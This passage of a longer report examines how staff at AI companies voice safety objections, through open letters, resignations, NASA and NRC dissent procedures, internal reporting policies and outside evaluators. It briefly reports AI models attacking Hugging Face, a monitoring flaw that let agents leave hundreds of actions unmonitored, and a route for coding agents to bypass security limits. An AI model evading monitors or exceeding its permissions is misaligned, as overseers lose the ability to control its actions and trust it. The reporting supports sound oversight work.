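The practice had existed since at least 2019, so the silence of people who left before May 2024 is weak evidence that they had no complaints. More public critics left OpenAI after 2024 than before, but criticizing the company had also become much less risky, so the increase doesn't prove that staff disagreed more.

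In June 2024, 13 people published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Robins-Early's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* reports that the signatories were current or former staff, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said staff already had an anonymous hotline.

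### A letter that employers endorsed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI research done by AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of such research.

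akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. It had 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and the rest from smaller groups. The count had reached 1,324 by the time Willison mentioned it in his weblog in early August.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes an estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI divisions had signed by that first evening. The estimate takes each company's size from LinkedIn and counts salespeople and recruiters along with researchers. The share among senior researchers was probably much higher.

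Signing was fairly safe because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their employers or strangers on the internet.

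The text was mild enough for people with very different views to sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. One OpenAI signatory said he was against stopping and looked forward to many kinds of superintelligent AI. Another, Micah Carroll, who works on detecting dangerous behaviour in models, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". Zvi agreed the wording was soft, but thought a stronger text would have attracted fewer and less important signatories.

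The signatures set a lower limit on how worried staff were. They reveal little about disputes inside any one company, because people who were about to fall out had signed the same sentence. Jasmine Wang signed it, as did Pachocki and Jain, and OpenAI dismissed her about two months later. Signatories could all want governments to make a joint slowdown possible and still disagree about whether their own employer should slow down first.

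The letter may have done more for people inside the AI companies. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge". An engineer who had thought that only a few colleagues were worried could now read hundreds of names, including those of several people who train models. One of them heads OpenAI's systems for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, so nobody had to be the first to speak publicly.

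### What Coxon, Robinson and Zarkesh claimed

Two researchers who resigned in February 2026 gave very different reasons. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she compared the company with Facebook and doubted that its promises about the adverts would last. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a letter saying the world was "in peril" from several crises at once, and planned to study poetry. He wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he hadn't expected so many people to be interested. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* suggests that his complaint had little to do with the AI industry.

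Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, had worked on pretraining rather than on a safety team. He had done so for three years, first at OpenAI and then, from earlier in 2026, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes at length. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

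Some headlines left out the limits of Coxon's criticism. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. He thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but he believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he was optimistic about agreements between American companies. He feared that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

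Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received his first shares, and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. This matters because sceptics have long suspected that talk of doom is a way to advertise the technology's power. Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but not that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

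Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, publicly agreed with much of the post and stayed at the company. According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10% over the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI more capable than humans would obey its creators. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered a news agency's request for comment.

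Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's in 2024 had 6.1 million. According to Fortune (2026), which made the comparison, the audience and the politics had changed more than the argument. Leike had led a safety team and could describe specific shortages firsthand, so view counts are a poor guide to how much new information a statement gives outsiders.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. In his essay in *The Atlantic*, which Mint quotes at length, he admitted that such a resignation had become "something of a cliché". He objected to the culture because he thought that people who had succeeded through extreme confidence would be optimistic by default about fixing problems as they arose, and that AI had become too dangerous for this. Business Today quotes his line that "the time for trial and error is over". He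 wanted companies to use safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

OpenAI replied that it pauses when it needs to. That can be true without refuting Robinson, because he objected to a way of working that keeps making pauses necessary. The company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and watching for bad behaviour earlier in training.

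The most unusual of the three statements came from someone who had worked on capabilities at Anthropic. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining the company in October 2024 to research how models learn to use computers, and later leading a team that built tools for its researchers. Zarkesh had lost confidence that the world was better off because Anthropic existed, and quit around the end of August partly for that reason.

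Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's staff and leaders are sincere, but argues in the letter that when people think their company is the one most likely to do good, almost any compromise that keeps it ahead can look altruistic. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic has an incentive to stay pessimistic about its rivals, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to justify racing them.

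When Anthropic dropped the commitment, it answered this kind of criticism by saying that pausing alone would leave the industry to less cautious companies. Zarkesh accepts that being in a position to influence others has real value. The letter also praises Anthropic for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next big pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh still thinks the harm from speeding up the race outweighs these benefits, but nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic.

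Many of the people involved are not on the side their job title suggests. Coxon and Zarkesh both worked on capabilities and left, while Jain runs safety at OpenAI and has stayed. A capabilities researcher may see more clearly how fast models are improving, and a safety researcher may think leaving would make things worse.

Zarkesh's letter also shows why a resignation statement should not be read as a record of what someone thought at work. It came out three months after Zarkesh left, following hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. Zarkesh writes that these conversations led to a considerably different understanding and strengthened earlier doubts. Some of the disagreement in the November letter may therefore not have existed in August, in which case Anthropic's managers could not have suppressed it.

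### Do companies give way because they fear losing staff?

Wiblin, a podcast host, argues that public pressure on AI companies has worked remarkably well for the small effort behind it. He thinks this is because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are scared that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people.

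The best evidence that staff have this power is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board reinstated its chief executive less than a week after dismissing him, because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. But the staff used their power to bring back someone the directors didn't trust, partly over safety processes. Many of them also had money at stake, because a sale of employee shares was pending. Investors were pressing for his return too, so staff pressure alone may not have been enough.

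OpenAI also backed down quickly over the agreements that silenced former employees. Its current staff had an obvious interest in the agreements, since they would all leave one day. Leike's resignation achieved less. OpenAI's leaders reassured the public, but his team was gone and he had not received the computing power he wanted.

One way to explain this is to compare costs. Suppose a policy will drive away 30 researchers, and replacing each one costs $5 million. The company should drop the policy if doing so costs less than the $150 million it would save. Releasing former staff from a promise costs almost nothing. A large share of a company's chips for several years could cost billions, so even a company afraid of losing the 30 researchers might let them leave.

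The pattern fits Wiblin's claim, but it would look much the same if executives were afraid of bad publicity instead. In Wiblin's own recent example, Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law under which only one official, going to one court, could have got dangerous AI training halted. After the text leaked and critics attacked it, Amodei conceded the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. Wiblin thinks the rewrite still won't let states stop a dangerous model, and he urges Anthropic's employees to object. The episode doesn't show whether the company feared its staff, its critics or the politicians who would have to vote for the law.

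If companies respond to complaints mainly because they fear losing staff, they should respond more to a complaint that angers their own researchers than to an equally loud one that angers only outsiders. They should also respond more when rivals are hiring. Anthropic would then be hard to influence this way because, as Zarkesh observes, few people leave it.

### Do the people who stay agree more?

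Departures can reduce the share of a team that wants more caution. Suppose 8 people in a team of 20 want the company to be more cautious. If five of them leave, along with one of the other 12, the cautious share falls from 40% to 3 in 14, or 21%. If the company then fills the six places and two of the new people are cautious, the share rises only to 25%.

Many people who worked on safety left OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) names eight who left around the same time as Sutskever and Leike or later, including Schulman. Kokotajlo, who had also resigned, estimated to the magazine that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. Axios suggested at the time that the May departures could be "the last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of speed.

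Open disagreement at OpenAI continued after the departures of 2024. Two years later, the statement about pacing had 330 signatures from OpenAI, two employees had warned executives about monitoring, and Balesni had argued against unreadable designs in front of the chief scientist. Balesni and Korbak had both joined after the departures. New critics can arrive as fast as old ones leave, particularly when people find new reasons to worry about the models. We can't tell whether objectors had become a smaller share of a much larger company, because nobody has published a count from either year.

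Many of those who left kept building AI elsewhere. Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov all left OpenAI in 2024, and all appear on the 2026 list as Anthropic employees. Some of OpenAI's critics had therefore moved to a competitor, which may be one reason a larger share of Anthropic's staff signed. Another possible reason is that Anthropic's chief executive signed.

Staff at Anthropic may share a belief about their own role. Hubinger and Coxon agree that the danger is enormous, but they disagree about whether a worried person should help build the technology. If people who answer no keep leaving, the company can end up with staff who are frightened of AI but nearly unanimous about continuing to build it. Zarkesh describes something close to this in the letter, recalling how hard it was to notice a bias that brilliant, well-meaning colleagues shared, and how painful it was for people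 who saw themselves as altruists to think that their work might do harm. This is one person's account, and people who leave have their own reasons to believe that those who stayed are deceiving themselves.

There is a practical case for staying. Suppose Ines, the safety tester, objects to five launches a year and wins a change one time in ten, or one change every two years. If she resigns and her replacement wins half as often, the company loses one change every four years. Her public statement would have to do more good than those lost changes would have done. Leike's statement drew a promise to do better. Coxon's reached an enormous audience, but no one has shown that it changed a particular decision. Ines would also lose access to the test results, so her criticism would gradually go out of date.

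The loss could be much larger if Ines is the one who usually speaks first. If the one person who speaks unprompted among the ten objectors with thresholds from 0 to 9 resigned, the other nine would stay silent and the executive would hear no objections.

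## What can a company do to hear objections before it decides?

Staff often resign or sign a public letter only after the company has made the decision they object to. The US space agency NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, have spent decades trying to get their staff's doubts to decision-makers earlier. AI developers now use some similar procedures.

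### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber seals meant to close it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried to stop it because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight and cold makes the rubber stiff.

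The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later questioned the people involved, including two NASA managers who had come away from a first telephone conference that afternoon with different impressions. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers were only raising questions that needed looking into, and decided not to inform the managers above him.

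In a second call that night, the engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that the worst leak of soot past a seal had happened on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C). Someone asked him to put a number on his concern, and he said he couldn't. Thiokol still recommended against launching below that temperature. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

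Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour to talk to their engineers. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch, and Boisjoly testified that no engineer argued for it. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager, told Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead.

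"We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the commission. Before other flights, Thiokol always had to prove that it was ready. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that it wasn't ready. Only one of the six joints of this type failed the next day, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong about five.

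The evidence was less one-sided than it looks now. Soot had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C), and Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, concedes in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that this weakened the engineers' case. Thiokol also had business reasons to give way. Its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year and included a $10 million penalty for a delay caused by the boosters.

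Thiokol's managers heard the engineers' objection and overruled it, but NASA's top officials never heard it. When the commission's chairman asked four of them whether they had known, all four said no. The commission thought it very unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Reinartz had kept the objection from them in the afternoon. At night, when Thiokol rejoined the call, one of its managers read out the decision, and nobody mentioned that the engineers still disagreed. Russell, who was in the room, still regrets not speaking up.

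### From Challenger to Columbia

In her 1996 study of the Challenger accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan put less weight on the messages that never arrived. Engineers had seen damage to the seals since 1981, and because it had not destroyed a shuttle, people came to accept it as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

NASA had a formal constraint that should have prevented Challenger's final flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the agency's booster manager, placed it on further launches after a seal failed in 1985, but then waived it six times in a row before that flight. The officials in charge of the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

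If Vaughan is right, a better way to get objections to top officials might not have saved Challenger, because those officials could have accepted the damage just as Mulloy had. But they would have been hearing for the first time that the engineers who knew the boosters best opposed a launch, and this might have made them question damage that others had got used to.

NASA changed its procedure so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. The change didn't help in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because foam had damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had asked during the flight for better pictures of the wing, and managers had refused. The new procedure didn't cover this dispute, which was among NASA's own staff and came after the launch. Investigators again blamed, among other things, barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion".

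They recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would not be responsible for costs or schedules. Under this arrangement, a manager like Mulloy could not have lifted a restriction on his own project. NASA later gave its engineering and safety specialists a line of authority separate from the projects they check.

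The shuttle flew 22 more times without a fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the new arrangement worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. At that rate, 22 flights in a row would succeed about 67% of the time anyway.

### How a nuclear regulator handles disagreement

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can formally refuse to concur with a document under review, or file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. Under the agency's directive on differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023), a panel of colleagues who know the subject reviews the opinion, and the employee who filed it has a say in choosing the panel. A senior manager then decides and must explain the decision, which the employee can appeal.

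This would help Ines's colleague Omar, who thinks objecting is pointless, by giving him a reasoned answer. The directive addresses Priya's fear of her manager by banning reprisals and allowing another manager to stand in for the person who filed.

Few people use the procedure. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing opinions in about ten years, at an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. It surveyed the 12 people who had filed one and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. These answers are encouraging, but the survey excluded anyone who had left the agency in frustration after filing an opinion.

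The NRC also studied its staff's fear of reprisals and released most of the results in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

| What staff believed | Earlier survey | 2015 survey |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| Truth can go up the chain of command without reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively seeks to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

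The first two figures had risen a long way by 2009 but hardly changed after that. In 2015, about 62% of staff said they would use one of the two formal procedures, and about 15% said they wouldn't. Of those who wouldn't, 82% (roughly one in eight of all staff) were worried about negative consequences, even though the agency had been encouraging formal dissent for decades.

It is harder to tell whether their fear was justified. A 2010 audit found several people whose performance scores fell right after they had refused to concur, but it could not establish that the refusals caused the lower scores. When the agency surveyed people who had used the procedures, so few took part that it blacked out their answers to protect them. The trade news site Utility Dive reported, based on an unredacted copy, that everyone who had filed a differing opinion and answered the 2016 survey felt excluded from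 work and passed over for advancement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* criticizes the agency but notes that "everyone" could have been a single person.

The procedure was also slow. The NRC aimed to settle a differing opinion in 135 working days, about half a year, which would be too late for someone who objects to a launch planned for the same week. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the NRC now aims for 11 to 21 working days, and two trials of the procedure for documents under review took 7.5 days on average. Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool ranks each objection by its importance for safety.

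The new schedule would be short enough for an AI company. But screening requires someone to judge how serious a problem is before the full review, and the objector and the manager may disagree about that. The reform also followed a law and an executive order that pressed the NRC to work faster, and it's too early to know whether the quicker reviews are as good as the slower ones.

### Getting an objection past a manager

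In one version of Ines's story, she asks her manager for two more weeks and he leaves the request out of the report. A written record of dissent would fix this if it went to the executive with the report and her manager couldn't edit it. Objecting would also seem less futile if the executive had to answer in writing. But Ines would have to put her name on a written objection to a launch, which wouldn't make her less afraid to object and may make her more afraid. Companies also have a reason to avoid such records, as Meta found when its staff's messages about chatbots turned up in court.

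Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The company must also document the reports the group receives and the reasons for its decisions, and employees can ask for a summary. Ines could learn from the summary that her request had gone missing, though perhaps only after the launch.

The *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), published in January, also lets an employee go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline where staff can report anonymously and Compliance can reply without learning who they are. OpenAI (2026) says in its announcement of the policy that it introduced the line in April 2024.

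OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. When someone reports misconduct, meaning a breach of the law or of company policy, OpenAI investigates. It aims to acknowledge the report within two working days and normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, for example because of weak safeguards or gaps in the launch process. Compliance discusses the concern with subject experts to check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. If not, it can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process isn't a formal investigation.

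The review suits Ines's problem well, because Compliance would ask whether the executive knew about her request and find out that he didn't. The review would help her much less if the executive had already refused, because Compliance checks how people reached a decision and can close the case if they followed a proper process. OpenAI tells staff that disagreement alone "does not mean something has gone wrong".

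The review could come too late even in the case it suits. The policy sets no deadline for dealing with safety concerns and doesn't provide for delaying a launch in the meantime. If Ines reported her concern on Tuesday, the company could release the model before Compliance had spoken to anyone.

OpenAI prohibits retaliation and defines it broadly enough to include deliberately isolating someone. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so if Ines got a poor review after objecting, she and her manager might disagree about whether it was retaliation. The policy also lists using unapproved communication channels and making unauthorised disclosures to third parties as misconduct. It can therefore protect a researcher who takes a safety worry to an outside colleague while also directing others to report that researcher. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn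 were in roughly this position.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower and, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks. Staff can report anonymously, and an employee has said that the form can be used on personal devices and by former staff. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's behaviour.

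The officer knows the subject better than a lawyer would. But he also helps judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, so a tester who thinks he got it wrong has to accuse him personally or ask him to review his own decision. A tester who accepts that everyone followed the rules but still thinks the launch should wait has nothing to report under this policy.

Anonymous reporting mainly helps people who are afraid to object, and it works only if they trust it. In *Call on AI Companies*, a post about its campaign for more openness, AIWI writes that many insiders at leading AI companies don't know, understand or trust their employers' reporting systems. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than dismissal. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful.

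AIWI also warns that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Most people try internal channels first, so the figure alone doesn't show that those channels are riskier. If 90% of objectors speak up internally, they will make up 90% of the cases even if going outside is just as risky.

### Should safety staff be able to stop a release?

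All these routes end with somebody who can say no to Ines. OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, but according to OpenAI (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved its safety concerns.

Giving safety staff a veto is the most direct remedy for futility, since Omar would only have to persuade other safety staff, who may be easier to convince than an executive with a launch date. The usual argument against a veto is that someone has to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and safety staff are responsible only for the risks. Even Boisjoly told the commission that managers had a right to hear an engineer's opinion and then decide for themselves.

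Challenger also shows how a veto can fail. When Hardy said he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, he in effect gave Thiokol a veto. NASA's managers then challenged the advice until Thiokol changed it. Thiokol depended on NASA for its largest contracts, much as a safety team depends on its company's executives for staff, computing power and pay. That dependence is a good reason to give the people who hold a veto separate funding, as the Columbia investigators recommended.

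Vetoes can also lead people to avoid the review. Suppose a safety body would block one launch in five, and each block delays the launch by ten weeks. Submitting a model then delays it by two weeks on average. If the capabilities team can avoid the review by splitting the launch into small updates, and this takes a week and a half, it saves half a week on average. If the body only gave advice, and the executive followed it half the time, submitting the model would delay it by one week on average, so splitting the launch would take longer than going through the review.

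Some evasion is less deliberate. Mulloy doesn't seem to have seen his six waivers as evasion, since he believed the seals had enough margin. One of the ethics staff interviewed in 2023 described product teams keeping release dates secret, which leaves reviewers no time to use any veto they have. A safety body may also hesitate to block anything if it alone will be blamed for the delay.

A limited power to delay might avoid some of these problems. For example, a senior tester could hold a release for two weeks, after which the executive would decide and explain the decision in writing. If testers held one launch in five, the average delay would be less than half a week, so few teams would bother to avoid submitting their models. Two weeks is also all that Ines wants. The company would need to limit holds, perhaps to two a year for each tester. An executive determined to release the model could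 still do so after the two weeks.

### Asking people what they think

The other methods depend on someone deciding to object. A company can also seek out objections, which helps when everyone is waiting for someone else to speak first.

A company can make it someone's job to disagree. In the example of ten people with different thresholds, a person assigned to challenge the launch would speak without waiting for the others, and might prompt them to speak too. Anthropic has a team that stress-tests its safety methods. In 2025 that team reviewed the company's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic published the review with the report. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes its later risk reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outsiders review them too.

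Colleagues expect an official challenger to object and may discount the objections, as Hirschman observed of the recognised doubters during the Vietnam War. A challenger who only reads the report will also miss whatever a manager left out of it, so in Ines's case the challenger would have to talk to the testers.

A company can also accept concerns that lack solid data as a reason to wait. Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" compared with earlier flights. Many people would keep such a concern to themselves because they believe they need solid data before they speak. The launch rules OpenAI adopted in 2025 address that belief by allowing testers' impressions alone to block a release, but they don't specify how strong those impressions must be.

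Anthropic has surveyed staff to help decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. One threshold in its earlier policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model, with better supporting software, could replace such a researcher within three months. According to the model's system card, two said it already could, and three said it probably would.

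Some of the five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace the researcher, and it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It also said it expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous.

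Asking people about inconsistent answers was reasonable, but the system card describes no similar conversations with the 11 who said no. Checking only the yes answers biases the result toward no. Suppose four of the 16 think the model qualifies, and a quarter of each group misreads the question. One of the four then says no and three of the other 12 say yes, so the company counts six yes answers. If it goes back to only those six, the three who misread the question correct themselves and the count falls to three. Going back to all 16 would have produced the correct count of four. People may also withdraw an inconvenient answer when their employer asks them to reconsider it, whether or not they have changed their minds.

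Still, a survey has an advantage over a hotline, because nobody has to be the first to object. Anthropic asked only about what the model could do, so the answers wouldn't have shown that someone like Ines wanted to postpone the release. It would take little effort to also ask whether employees want a delay.

### What the outside ratings measure

AIWI's campaign rated companies only on whether they published their whistleblowing policies and results, so a company with an excellent hotline but a secret policy would do badly. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of the six rated companies that had published its policy. Anthropic has since published one too. AIWI wrote that, from talking to staff, it had an "okay" impression of at least one company's system, regardless of its rating.

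Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies' safety frameworks contain certain commitments, without judging how good those commitments are. The median governance score was 20%, although a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which separate staff check whether a company follows its own rules.

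AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the best source on how good OpenAI's new policy is. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the previous policy, and found that the new one at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It welcomed the separate process for safety concerns. But it found no way to appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and no sign that OpenAI monitors how well the system works. It also couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from the company's executives. The assessment is preliminary and covers the written policy, which may differ from OpenAI's practice.

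Other ratings rely on what companies report about themselves. For the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said their policies protect people who report a concern in good faith without being certain. Such a promise is useful to a tester with a vague worry, but outsiders can't tell from these answers whether the companies keep it.

None of these ratings measures how often an objection changes a decision, so a company could score well on all of them and still release every model on schedule. A formal channel can make objections easier to dismiss. Boisjoly said he'd had his say and saw no point in doing more, although the officials who made the final decision had not heard him. If Compliance tells Ines that the right people considered her concern, she may drop the matter, and her manager can cite the review if anyone asks.

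That is a reason to ask for results from formal channels, but not a good reason to do without them. The manager who left out Ines's request could have done so more easily without any. The seven NRC employees who thought their objections had improved a decision are also some evidence that formal dissent can do more than let people vent. The NRC publishes summaries of its decisions on differing opinions, but when AIWI began its campaign, no major AI company published anything comparable.

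A company could report each year how many objections its staff raised before launches, how many reached the executive who decided, and how many led to a delay or another change. It could also report how many objectors still worked there a year later. A low rate of changes would be hard to interpret, since most of the objections might have been mistaken. But if 40 objections had reached executives and none had changed anything, Omar would have good reason to stay quiet.

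## Do outside evaluators and whistleblower laws change what staff can say?

Hotlines, surveys and review committees inside an AI company all report to someone the company pays. An outside evaluator could give Ines someone else to tell, produce evidence that neither she nor Tomas controls, and publish a warning that an executive would find harder to ignore than a line in an internal report. Whistleblower laws can make it expensive for a company to punish her for talking.

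In the speaking-up model, Ines kept quiet when she valued the delay at 100, had a 5% chance of getting it and expected to lose 10 by asking. An evaluator that can check her finding and report it under its own name might raise the chance to 12% and lower her expected loss to 3, so she would speak up. But if the evaluator has to tell the company that she approached it, her expected loss might rise to 15, and she would keep quiet again.

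### What evaluators found at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI, testing the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

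The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring in 2026 could have used evidence like this, which was specific and came from people with no stake in delaying or defending a launch. But the pilot began after the models had attacked Hugging Face, so it doesn't show whether such evidence would have changed the executives' minds beforehand.

Outsiders learned much less from the pilot than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI removed, so readers can't tell whether it was a commercial detail or the most worrying finding.

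METR had been able to say more about its separate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, for which three people spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) begins by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers can therefore tell how far to trust the published text without learning anything confidential.

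An evaluator can also change what a company writes. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. The updated review anticipated changes to the public report, and METR expected Anthropic to make them. An Anthropic employee who had objected to the same parts of the report would have had an outside evaluator publicly agreeing with them.

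### What the autumn agreements allow

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

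METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Under these terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI too. The contracts OpenAI announced in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower than that. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is helping to monitor and repair training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.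 METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a smaller project than the broad survey it had proposed.

| Arrangement | Which staff can talk to the evaluators | What the evaluators can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Staff in general, except on excluded subjects | Their own findings, with narrow redactions they can dispute |
| OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood | Some technical staff | A broad summary, without disclosing redactions themselves |
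| OpenAI and Apollo | Approved staff, and others if OpenAI is told | Two reports, in which they can explain how redactions affect their conclusions |

Zvi points out that none of the four new contracts is for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator with that job could look for a request like Ines's, which her manager left out of the report. Transluce may come closer to doing that job in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to run a longer assessment that includes information on how test results affect release decisions.

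OpenAI said that such assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a fair reason to start with short projects, but it doesn't explain why the company promised more in September than it offered in November.

### Can staff speak to an evaluator in private?

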